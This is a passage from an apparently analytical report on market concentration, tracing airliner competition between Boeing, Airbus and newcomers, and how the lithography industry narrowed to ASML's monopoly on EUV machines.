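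Both authorities worried more about Boeing's new exclusive contracts. American Airlines, Delta and Continental had each promised to buy only Boeing jets for about 20 years. American ordered 103 planes and received the right to buy 527 more at protected prices, with as little as 15 months' notice. The FTC estimated that the three contracts closed off 11 percent of the world market, while the European Commission estimated that they covered 13 percent of the planes airlines had not yet ordered. The Commission feared that other large airlines would want the same terms. Similar contracts with the ten largest airlines, whose first orders allow a maker to launch a new plane, would have closed off over 40 percent of the market.

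The Commission approved the merger after Boeing promised not to enforce the three exclusivity clauses and, with a narrow exception, not to sign new ones until August 2007. Boeing also agreed to license patents from government-funded work to other aircraft makers. The promise not to enforce the existing clauses mattered in 2011, when American ordered 260 narrow-bodies from Airbus and 200 from Boeing.

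### Why airlines stay with one family of planes

Fleet commonality is the extent to which an airline's planes share cockpits, parts and procedures. A pilot needs separate training to fly a different type, usually including weeks in a simulator. An airline with two types also needs two stocks of spare parts, mechanics who know both, and spare crews for each. The European Commission found that these costs often led airlines to choose a plane that had more in common with their fleet, even when a competing one was cheaper. Every airline that answered its questions on the subject stressed that its existing fleet mattered. This is a reason to doubt Benkard's view that switching costs in this industry are small.

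Switching costs still did not save McDonnell Douglas. It had made 24 percent of the airliners in service in 1996 but had only 6 percent of orders, while Airbus had 14 percent of the fleet and 30 percent of orders. An existing fleet protects a maker only if its new planes have enough in common with the old ones.

This gives makers a strong reason to build a derivative, an updated version of an old design, instead of a new plane. In 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which put new engines on the A320, in service since 1988. The new engines provided most of the fuel savings of a new plane at a fraction of the development cost, and A320 pilots could fly it with little extra training. Boeing had been considering a new narrow-body, but American's 2011 order pushed it to offer the 737 MAX instead, which put new engines on a plane that had entered service in 1968.

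Commonality between aircraft models is worth money to airlines. Southwest Airlines flies only 737s, and Boeing's contract promised it a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that made it behave more like the older 737. That software contributed to two fatal crashes.

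Airlines want a second supplier even if they never buy from it, because the threat of switching lowers the price. In an article held by European Sources Online, David Henderson of the Association of European Airlines said at the time of the merger that two large competitors were enough of a guarantee. Of the 561 airlines the European Commission counted in 1996, 413, most of them small, flew planes from only one maker. A large airline can divide its orders more cheaply because each half of its fleet is big enough to justify its own pilots and spare parts. Dividing orders also leaves it less exposed if regulators ground one type. A third maker would improve every airline's bargaining position a little more, but each would rather have other airlines bear the cost of flying the new maker's planes.

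### Bombardier's CSeries

The Canadian company Bombardier launched the CSeries in 2008 for the smaller end of the narrow-body market, with roughly 100 to 150 seats. Airbus developed the A320neo partly in response. The CSeries was a new design with new engines, and airlines that flew it generally liked it. But it entered service in 2016, more than two years late, and its development cost had risen from about $3.4 billion to over $5 billion. Quebec's government had to put in $1 billion for almost half of the programme.

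The established makers could also cut prices where a newcomer was bidding. In 1995, the Scandinavian airline SAS was about to buy 50 of McDonnell Douglas's proposed MD-95s for $20 million each when Boeing offered 737s at about $19 million, according to a newspaper report cited by the European Commission. The Commission calculated that Boeing could not have made a profit at that price. A salesman involved believed that Boeing wanted to stop the MD-95 from being launched.

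Bombardier won a large order from Delta in 2016, but Boeing complained that the price was below cost, and the US Commerce Department announced duties of almost 300 percent. Boeing's complaint helped push Bombardier into a deal with Airbus, Boeing's only large rival. In October 2017 Bombardier agreed to give Airbus a majority stake in the programme for no cash. Three months later the US International Trade Commission rejected the complaint, so the duties never took effect. Airbus took control in July 2018 and renamed the plane the A220. Within days the American airline JetBlue ordered 60. The plane was the same, but customers no longer had to wonder whether its maker would survive, and Airbus could bargain harder with suppliers.

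### COMAC's C919

China's state-owned COMAC has backing that Bombardier lacked, and the state also controls large domestic airlines that can buy its planes. Its C919 competes with the A320 and the 737. COMAC delivered the first C919 in December 2022 and had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, nearly all to China's three largest airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Airbus delivered 74 aircraft in October 2026 alone. Airlines use their C919s fairly intensively, averaging 3.2 flights a day per aircraft against 3.7 for the A320, but COMAC isn't producing enough of them.

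COMAC depends on Western suppliers for major parts, including engines made by a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries fell by 35 percent in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its access to engines and avionics. The US Commerce Department has begun to limit how many aircraft parts it licenses for export to COMAC, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. The United States can therefore directly slow a competitor to Boeing, no matter how much the Chinese government spends.

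The C919 also lacks the European certification it needs to sell widely abroad. Air China flew the type's first international route, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, in August 2026 (Euronews, *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?*, 2026). European test pilots were finishing their flights in July and had found no major hardware risks, according to unnamed sources cited in Chen's *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (2026), but the date of approval remained unclear. China has some leverage because it is a major Airbus customer. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) links delayed Airbus deliveries in China to Europe's slow progress on the C919.

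### Why Boeing's crises did not let in a third firm

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight, and regulators limited Boeing's production. Boeing workers went on strike that autumn. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 157 in 2020, when the pandemic also hurt demand, and were only 348 in 2024.

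An airline that wanted to leave Boeing had almost no alternative but Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. Switching meant giving up a place in Boeing's queue, joining the back of Airbus's, and retraining pilots. Airbus had taken over the CSeries three months before the first crash, and the C919 did not carry paying passengers until 2023. Both planes had taken eight years or more to develop, so a company that started a new plane in 2019 in response to the crashes would probably still be testing it. Boeing also raised $25 billion by selling bonds in 2020 and over $20 billion by selling new shares in 2024, which gave it time to recover.

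Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025 and ended the year with over 6,100 on order, about ten years' worth at that pace. Airbus delivered 793 and had about 8,750 on order. In the first ten months of 2026, Airbus delivered another 621 and took 1,305 net orders, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026), which brings its order book to roughly 9,400. *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December* (Corry, 2026) estimates that Airbus had delivered 704 to 711 by the end of November. To reach its target of 870 for the year, it would have to beat its monthly record of 138 by more than 20 planes in December.

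A new maker would find it hard to take advantage of these long queues, even though airlines would pay for earlier delivery. It would need engines, and the companies that make them for narrow-bodies are already struggling to supply Airbus and Boeing. It would also need to convince airlines that it would still be supplying parts in thirty years.

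## Lithography, 1965 to 2005: leaders replaced at each new generation

Chipmakers at the leading edge need new lithography machines every few years, whereas airlines keep planes for decades. Each purchase lets a chipmaker change supplier, and between 1965 and 2005 chipmakers often did. The lead passed from American companies to Nikon and Canon of Japan, and then to ASML.

### How the machine limits the chip

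A lithography machine prints the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, and the machine shines light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. The chipmaker washes away the exposed resist, then adds or removes material where the wafer is bare. By the late 1980s a wafer could go through this cycle twenty times, and each layer had to line up precisely with the one before.

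Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, as Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, points out, so chipmakers keep asking for machines that print finer detail. The size of the finest detail is roughly

resolution = k₁ · λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist. In the late 1970s λ was 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), NA was about 0.167 and k₁ was about 1, so the finest detail was about 2.6 microns wide.

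Doubling the aperture halves the size of the finest detail a machine can print, but it cuts the depth of focus (the range of heights at which the image stays sharp) to a quarter. Experts therefore expected optical lithography to stop improving at about 1.4 microns, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-rays as a replacement. But lens makers produced much wider apertures, chipmakers learned to manage with less depth of focus, and better resists lowered k₁. By 1994 optical machines were printing details well under a micron. The machines cost $2 million to $3 million each, up from a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s.

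### Five types of machine

Kulicke and Soffa launched the first commercially successful machine in 1965 and had nearly all of a very small market for nine years. It was a contact aligner, which pressed the mask against the wafer and often damaged one or the other. A proximity aligner held the mask slightly above the wafer, which made the mask's shadow blurrier. Perkin-Elmer's projection scanner used mirrors to sweep an image of the mask across the wafer. GCA's stepper projected the image through a lens onto one small area, then moved the wafer and repeated the exposure. Nikon's second-generation stepper had a larger lens and realigned itself at each area.

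Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, gathered the research costs and sales of every product-development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found that leaders usually invested heavily in the next type of machine and still did badly:

| Type of machine | Leading firm's share of sales to 1986 | Share of a firm that led an earlier type |
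|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Projection scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The table simplifies the succession. Canon's proximity aligner became popular only in the late 1970s, after Perkin-Elmer had launched its scanner, and many chipmakers bought the aligner because it was cheaper. Nikon's 70 percent comes from the first few years of its generation. Canon also had a respectable share of several types of tool without leading in most of them, so a firm that lost the lead did not always leave the market.

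### Why experience misled the leaders

In 1973, Kasper Instruments was supplying about half of all contact aligners when it added a proximity mode to its machine. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer matters only while the machine lines them up, because they touch during the exposure. Proximity printing requires the mechanism to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure, and how well it does this depends on the parts around it.

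Kasper modified the gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about misaligned patterns, the company blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had been the usual cause with contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and decided it was a copy of theirs. They did not notice the redesigned gap mechanism because they had never needed to check that part closely. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

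Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation. The components and the science behind them stay much the same, but the way they work together changes. A company that has made one design for years organizes its departments and the way it diagnoses problems around that design. Nikon had improved how the lens interacted with the rest of the machine, but GCA grouped its engineers by component, so few were responsible for that interaction. GCA at first dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of steppers would improve, but underestimated the combined effect of better lenses and resists.

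A completely new technology would have been easier to recognize as a threat. These changes looked minor, so the leaders treated them as routine.

Evidence from inside Canon a decade later supports this explanation. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) reports a chief engineer there saying that 90 percent of the know-how for solving problems was rules of thumb drawn from past data, and that theory explained only the rest. Most of the rules learned on steppers did not apply to the step-and-scan machines that followed, which move the mask and the wafer together during each exposure. Lockheed lost its experience gradually as workers left, but a lithography company could lose the use of much of its experience even if every engineer stayed.

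Henderson and Clark conducted their interviews after the leaders had failed, when it was easy to see which details had mattered. They also acknowledge other causes of the failures. Kasper, for example, changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s and struggled to run a high-volume factory.

### Nikon and Canon replace the Americans

GCA made about 90 percent of the world's steppers when Nikon launched its first one in 1980, but by 1983 Nikon was the largest supplier in Japan. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995) cites a former GCA executive who said that Japanese customers found GCA's stepper slow and unreliable, but that GCA believed a machine good enough for American chipmakers should be good enough for Japanese ones. This mistake hurt GCA because Japanese companies went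 on to make at least 90 percent of one generation of memory chips in the 1980s.

The Japanese government also helped, though less directly than European governments helped Airbus. From 1976 it paid about half the cost of a four-year research project by five Japanese chipmakers, with a total budget of around $72 million a year. Nikon and Canon were not members and did not share in the results, but the project paid them to build prototypes. Canon's payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of its development costs. Pieczulewski thinks the specifications helped Nikon and Canon more than the money did, because the two firms learned from them what five very large customers would want. In the United States, government support did not restore GCA's position.

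Nikon and Canon both had relevant experience before they made steppers. Canon had worked on lithography machines since the early 1970s and had led the market for proximity aligners. Nikon was new to lithography, but it had made high-quality microscope lenses since 1925 and also made precise telescope controls, so it already had much of the skill needed to build a stepper.

Customers could also change suppliers more easily than airlines can. Pieczulewski interviewed managers at six American chipmakers and found that they tried to stay free to switch. But switching had drawbacks. Intel bought only Japanese machines for years, mostly Nikon's, because it could easily adapt them to its own processes.

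The figures for 1982 and 1989 below come from Pieczulewski, and the later ones from Chuma and Aoshima, who may define the market slightly differently:

| Share of world market | 1982 | 1989 | 1995 | 2000 | First half of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer (later SVGL) | 33% | 6% | not given | 7% | part of ASML |
| GCA | 10% | 9% | not given | not given | not given |
| Nikon | 14% | 38% | 45% | 36% | 31% |
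| Canon | 16% | 24% | 29% | 21% | 20% |
| ASML | not yet founded | 9% | 14% | 30% | 45% |

### ASML's rise and its modular design

The Dutch electronics company Philips had been developing steppers since the early 1970s. In 1984 it founded ASML with ASM International, which made other chipmaking equipment. According to ASML's *History*, the new company still had few customers by 1988 and could not support itself. ASM International withdrew, and ASML survived because one member of Philips's board persuaded the others to put in more money. The PAS 5500, a stepper launched in 1991, finally brought in enough customers for ASML to make a profit, and the company listed its shares in 1995.

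ASML bought most of its machine from others. The German optics company Zeiss made the lenses, and Philips made the stages, the platforms that move the mask and the wafer. ASML's own factory added less than 10 percent of the value. The design was modular, so engineers could develop and test its large units separately. A customer could slide out the wafer stage, clean it and put it back, and the machine would recalibrate itself in half an hour. ASML used the same PAS 5500 body throughout the 1990s, even as the light source changed, and usually added only one or two new functions at a time. Nikon and Canon had to redesign their stages and lenses together when they moved to step-and-scan machines.

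Chuma and Aoshima doubt that outsourcing and modularity were the main causes of ASML's success, though many people in the industry credit them. GCA and Hitachi had also bought lenses from Zeiss, and both left the market. Zeiss and Philips worked so closely with ASML, exchanging engineers and sharing research, that the three were almost one company. The machine's units also interfered with each other, so nobody could simply bolt them together. Assembling and adjusting an ASML machine took 44 to 70 days, including work at the customer's factory, compared with 76 to 120 days for a Nikon machine. That looks like a real advantage for ASML, but Japanese chipmakers said the difference in delivery times had since disappeared.

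Chuma and Aoshima give more weight to how much ASML learned from other companies. At IMEC, a research institute in Belgium, chipmakers such as Intel and Texas Instruments worked with makers of resists and other equipment to test ASML's machines. Japanese chipmakers, by contrast, had long kept their processes secret from Nikon and Canon. ASML also benefited from better ways of measuring lens errors, which had ended Nikon and Canon's lead in optics by the late 1990s.

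Chuma (2005), in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, later gave modularity more credit. He argued that dividing a very complex machine into units, even imperfectly, helps specialists in different companies see how it fits together while they are still developing it. If he is right, ASML's design partly solved the problem that had defeated Kasper and GCA.

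The machine makers also gained and lost ground as their customers did. Using market shares from 1986 to 2003, Chuma found that Nikon and Canon gained share after Japan's share of the world chip market grew, and lost share after it shrank. Nikon also lost share when the industry moved to deep ultraviolet light, so weaker customers were only part of its problem. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 18 years of data. ASML sold about half the machines bought in Taiwan, where TSMC, which Philips had helped found, was growing fast.

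### 157 nanometres or water?

By 2002 the most advanced machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the industry planned to move to 157 nanometres. The shorter wavelength required lenses made of calcium fluoride crystal, which was hard to make, as well as new resists and mask covers.

Immersion lithography, another way to print finer detail, keeps the 193-nanometre light and fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. The numerical aperture equals n · sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone of light and n is the refractive index of the material in the gap. In air n is 1, so the aperture cannot exceed 1. In water n is about 1.44 for this light, which has the same effect as shortening the wavelength to 134 nanometres (193/1.44). Immersion was therefore expected to print finer detail than 157-nanometre light in air, with far fewer changes to the rest of the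 process. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* describes immersion as the conservative choice.

All three companies were developing 157-nanometre machines in early 2003. Nikon had also put immersion on its roadmap for both wavelengths, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003), and was backing a method that used electrons instead of light. In May 2003 Intel dropped 157 nanometres from its plans. InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* predicted that this would hurt ASML and Nikon most. Silicon Semiconductor reported that a Nikon representative later said 157-nanometre lithography was "on the back burner", while Canon said it would continue developing it. By August 2004 all three were promising production immersion machines for the following year, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds*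 (2004).

ASML introduced its first immersion machine in 2003 and followed with one for volume production in 2006. In 2007 it shipped a machine with an aperture of 1.35. Its best machine without water had reached 0.93, so, all else equal, the new one could print details 31 percent smaller.

Between 2001 and 2011, Nikon's share of machines sold fell from 41.6 to 27.8 percent and Canon's from 34.8 to 15.2 percent, while ASML's rose from 22.4 to 57 percent, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*. Choosing the wrong wavelength probably does not explain Nikon's decline, since ASML had also invested in 157 nanometres and Nikon had planned for immersion early. Nikon had also been losing ground since the late 1990s. It owned patents that ASML was using, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay it $147 million to settle the dispute, but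 Nikon did not win back its customers.

Immersion also looks like an architectural innovation, because putting water between the lens and a fast-moving wafer makes familiar parts interact in new ways. This time, however, the leading company kept its lead.

### Fewer firms, despite the turnover

As long as machine designs kept changing, neither expensive equipment nor long experience protected the leaders. The evidence about cost is weaker than the evidence about experience, because the early machines were simple and cheap enough for Kasper to supply half the market five years after its founding. ASML, which entered when the machines were far more complex, needed years of support from Philips, and no later newcomer had reached the leading edge by 2005.

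The market also narrowed as its leaders changed. On the shares above, its HHI rose from roughly 1,700 in 1982, equivalent to about six equal firms, to roughly 3,400 in early 2002, equivalent to about three. Each change of leader pushed out some of the older companies, and eventually few were left that could afford to develop the next type of machine, which would use EUV light. The lead among AI developers has also changed hands several times, but the history of lithography suggests that the field could still narrow.

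## EUV lithography, 1986 to 2026: how ASML became the only supplier

In the mid-2000s ASML, Nikon and Canon all promised customers production-ready EUV machines by 2009. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and the first phones containing EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) puts ASML's share of the EUV market at 100 percent and its share of all lithography at roughly 90 percent.

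### Why EUV was so hard

EUV is attractive because of its resolution. The smallest detail a machine can print is k₁ · λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture of the optics, and k₁ depends on the process. λ/NA is 193/1.35, or 143 nm, for the best immersion machines and 13.5/0.33, or 41 nm, for the first production EUV machines. With the same k₁, the EUV machines print details three and a half times finer.

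Chipmakers can also get finer detail from older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by splitting one pattern across several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and can add defects. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The vacuum rules out many ordinary materials because they give off gases. The mirrors are stacks of layers, each less than 4 nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections add up only if the thickness is almost perfectly even. Hacker writes in *How ASML took over the world* that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high.

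Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and the machine needs about a dozen of them, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. The share that reaches the wafer is

0.70¹² ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percent. With mirrors that reflected 60 percent it would be 0.2 percent. Small improvements in the coatings therefore matter a lot, and the light source has to be very powerful to make up for the losses.

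No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres. ASML's source releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 microns wide. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into a plasma at nearly 220,000°C, which emits EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light, but debris from the exploding tin gradually makes the mirror less reflective.

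EUV machines could print fine patterns long before they could print them fast enough to be worth buying. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML needed a 250-watt light source to print 125 wafers an hour. For years, sources produced only a few watts. In 2013 the Californian company Cymer reported more than 10. If output rises in proportion to power, a 10-watt source prints five wafers an hour, so a chipmaker would need 25 machines, at over $100 million each, to match one with a 250-watt source.

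### From Kinoshita's images to EUV LLC

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read about the new layered mirrors in the mid-1980s and used them to project the first EUV images. When he presented the results in 1986, much of his audience did not believe him. Bell Labs also met skepticism that year when it asked the US government to fund similar work. A reviewer replied that chips would never need details as small as 0.1 microns.

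Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, proposed a complete EUV system in 1988, and the government began paying for research. Livermore worked on the mirrors, Sandia on the light source and Berkeley on testing equipment. In 1992, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for the company's own EUV research.

The Department of Energy, which ran the laboratories, then cut its budget and stopped funding the programme. In response, Intel set up EUV LLC in 1997, a consortium of chipmakers that came to include Motorola, AMD, Micron, IBM and Germany's Infineon. The members committed $250 million and paid the full cost of the laboratories' EUV research, which employed more than 100 people. In return, the consortium owned the resulting patents, and its shareholders got the first right to buy the machines.

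Most of the industry expected another technology to win. In 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, an American chip research consortium, ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. Canon had invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams. ASML also had a joint venture working on electron beams, but closed it in 2001 because the method printed too slowly and EUV looked likely to last for more chip generations. Nikon kept trying to commercialize its electron-beam machine until 2005.

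### Who could license the results

Because EUV LLC relied on government laboratories, its contract required members to use the results to support American manufacturing. Japanese companies led in lithography by then, and the first question a reporter asked about the consortium was how the government would keep Japan from benefiting. The government would not let EUV LLC license the technology to Nikon or Canon.

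Silicon Valley Group (SVG), an American firm, was the only established lithography company in the consortium at the start. Hacker puts its market share at 5 percent, against ASML's 20 percent, and the chipmakers did not want to depend on such a small supplier. Intel pushed for ASML, and American and Japanese companies regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground. Some US officials objected that a foreign company would get technology that taxpayers had helped create.

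When ASML joined in 1999, it promised to build an American factory comparable in size to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share the findings of its European research programme. Hacker describes narrower terms, with a research centre instead of a factory and a parts rule that covered only machines sold in the United States, and says nobody ever enforced them. About 80 percent of ASML's spending now goes to suppliers in Europe and the Middle East.

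In 2001 ASML bought SVG, which was short of cash. American regulators reviewed the purchase on national security grounds and made ASML sell SVG's optics business, Tinsley, but let it keep the rest. This left no American company making lithography machines. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and gave it a close relationship with Intel, which had long bought from SVG. It also left ASML as the only lithography company in EUV LLC.

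Nikon and Canon had to rely on Japan's own government-supported programme. It exchanged technical results with EUV LLC from 2001 and reported a working prototype in 2002, but by 2003 observers described it as behind. A former head of EUV LLC later blamed the lack of competition in EUV on the consortium's failure to foresee that the US government would block licences for Japanese firms.

The ban did not make Nikon give up on EUV. In 2007, only a year after ASML shipped its first prototypes, Nikon announced that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. The ban probably set the Japanese firms back a few years and weakened their customers' confidence. But EUV LLC had closed in 2004 without working out how to make a powerful enough light source, flawless masks and sensitive resists, so most of the expensive work still lay ahead of ASML, Nikon and Canon.

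### From prototype to production

EUV LLC had aimed to have a machine in a chip factory by 2004. Immersion lithography then kept the older light useful for longer than planned, which made EUV less urgent. At a conference in 2005, a speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer with EUV at a profit.

ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and the New York machine printed the first test chips in 2008. Samsung received the first pre-production machine in 2010. It cost $120 million, whereas ASML and Nikon had been quoting prices of $15 million to $20 million in 2001.

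The light source was the last major obstacle. ASML agreed in 2012 to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion, then paid for a much larger effort to increase the source's power. Its engineers worked inside the factories of TSMC, which needed better chips for Apple. Together they redesigned the droplet generator to produce droplets half the size that gave the same amount of light. Smaller droplets left less debris, so the mirror lasted longer and the machine stopped less often. Their target was 500 wafers a day for a month, or about 21 an hour.

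A lithography company could learn these things only if a chipmaker would run a slow, unreliable machine in its own factory for years. ASML had three such customers. *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, from TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers, puts EUV's turning point in 2016, when the machines met customers' productivity requirements. Chipmakers began to invest heavily in 2018. In 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk, Samsung released the first phones that used EUV chips.

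### What it cost and who paid

VerWey's history gives these sums, some of which also paid for other kinds of lithography:

| Who paid | When | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the US military research agency | 1991 to 2005 | about $1 billion | Advanced lithography of several kinds |
| Intel | 1992 | $200 million | Its own EUV research |
| EUV LLC | 1997 | $250 million | Research at the national laboratories |
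| Intel | 2003 | $90 million | Nikon bonds |
| Intel | Early 2000s | $20 million | Investment in Cymer |
| Intel, Samsung and TSMC | 2012 | $6 billion | ASML shares and research |

These payments were only part of what the industry spent on EUV. Hacker cites estimates that the total had passed $20 billion by 2014, five years before the first products. That figure is rough because it depends on how much of each company's research counts as EUV. By 2015, ASML was spending over $1 billion a year on research of all kinds, more than twice as much as in 2010.

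The 2012 payments were part of ASML's "customer co-investment program". Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Intel took a 15 percent stake, TSMC 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent, which gave ASML's three largest customers a combined 23 percent of the company. About a quarter of the money directly funded research over five years, and the rest paid for the shares.

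### Why customers paid for only one supplier

By 2012 the chipmakers had no second EUV supplier to fund, because Nikon had dropped EUV the year before. They could finance ASML or keep adding exposures on older machines, most of which they also bought from ASML. It had two thirds of the lithography market by 2010 and could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent sold for $30 million. Helping ASML to a monopoly in EUV therefore increased their dependence less than it might seem. Their shares in ASML also protected them a little, because if it raised prices, 23 cents of every extra dollar of profit would belong to the three customers.

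Keeping two suppliers would have been very expensive, because few customers buy EUV machines and they buy few of them. ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine in December 2020, ten years after the first. If each supplier had to spend $10 billion on development, a single supplier could recover that by earning $100 million above production cost on each of 100 machines. Two suppliers that split those sales evenly would each have to earn $200 million above production cost per machine, more than the full price of a machine at the time.

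Intel made a small attempt to support a second supplier when it bought $90 million of Nikon bonds in 2003, partly to secure Nikon's commitment to EUV. But that was about 2 percent of what Intel later promised ASML, and Nikon had to repay it. A larger payment would also have helped Intel's competitors, since Samsung and TSMC would have benefited from lower prices without contributing. Airlines face the same problem in supporting a third maker of airliners.

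The timing made it even harder to fund a second supplier. While Nikon was still developing EUV machines, nobody knew whether the technology would ever work, and paying two companies to develop it looked wasteful. When the chipmakers committed billions, they needed one working machine as soon as possible.

### How much was chance?

The direct cause of ASML's monopoly was that Canon and Nikon stopped developing EUV. Both decisions look reasonable. Each company had to pay roughly the same to develop EUV, so at 2011 market shares the development cost per machine sold was about twice as high for Nikon as for ASML, and nearly four times as high for Canon. The financial crisis had also reduced their income. Nikon quit before building a factory and selling machines at a loss, so it lost much less than Lockheed did on the L-1011.

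ASML's exclusive suppliers contributed less to these exits than their importance today suggests. Zeiss makes all the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, but Nikon had always made its own optics, so it did not need Zeiss. ASML bought Cymer after both rivals had stopped, and it did not agree to buy 24.9 percent of Zeiss's chip-equipment business until 2016. These ties are more of an obstacle to a newcomer today, because it would have to find another company able to make such mirrors.

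ASML's openness, which had helped it with earlier machines, may have mattered more. Hacker points out that Nikon and Canon, working alone, had to solve every EUV problem at their own expense. ASML makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself, and some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest.

Luck played a large part in ASML's success. If the Department of Energy had not cut its budget, chipmakers might never have controlled the research or been able to bring in a Dutch company. If SVG had been stronger, chipmakers might not have wanted to bring one in. EUV LLC's researchers compared six approaches to the light source and at first ranked tin plasma last. ASML had nearly closed in 1988.

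Chance had less to do with how many suppliers survived. With so few machines to sell, two suppliers could hardly both have recovered their costs unless a government had paid for one of them, as European governments did for Airbus. Japan supported EUV research, but it did not fund Nikon through the expensive years after 2010. A Japanese licence might have kept Nikon working on EUV a little longer, but it would not have increased the number of customers.

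### ASML's position in late 2026

ASML (2026) expected to be able to build around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and is considering another 30 percent increase for 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that demand is still growing faster than planned capacity. Some customers have begun to discuss machines for 2029 and 2030.

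ASML earned almost €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with €2.1 billion on €7.5 billion a year earlier. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that ASML expects its EUV sales to grow by more than 45 percent over the year. As a monopolist with long queues, ASML could probably charge more than it does, but it has only a handful of large customers and will need them to test its next machines.

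The next machine, High-NA EUV, is already on sale. It uses the same light with a numerical aperture of 0.55, so λ/NA falls from 41 to about 25 nanometres and the machine can print details as small as 8 nanometres. Its mirrors are twice as large and ten times as heavy. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* put the price at around $350 million in 2025, almost double that of the previous model, and the speed at over 180 wafers an hour. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use High-NA in volume production by 2025. ASML (2025) recorded revenue from one High-NA machine in the third quarter of that year, so customers seem to be adopting it slowly, much as they did the first EUV machines.

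### The challengers

Canon is trying to avoid the difficulties of EUV light. Its nanoimprint machine presses a patterned mould into liquid resin on the wafer, then hardens the resin with ordinary ultraviolet light. Canon estimates that this costs about 40 percent less than a comparable ASML machine. It prints 110 wafers an hour, but a speck of dirt on the mould repeats the same flaw across the wafer, and each new layer is hard to line up with the one below. Nanoimprint has done best in products such as phone displays and is now starting to be used in memory chips, which tolerate more defects than processors. The head of Canon's optical division thinks chipmakers could use it alongside EUV for the less demanding steps.

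American start-ups are working on new sources of light. xLight, chaired by former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, was raising $350 million to build an EUV source, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). It wants to produce light centrally and supply it to many machines, like a utility. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company is seeking an agreement with ASML, so its success may strengthen ASML instead of replacing it. Another start-up, Substrate, wants to replace EUV with X-rays from a particle accelerator. In 2025 it published images of very fine printed patterns, but images of single patterns do not show that a machine is fast or can align dozens of layers.

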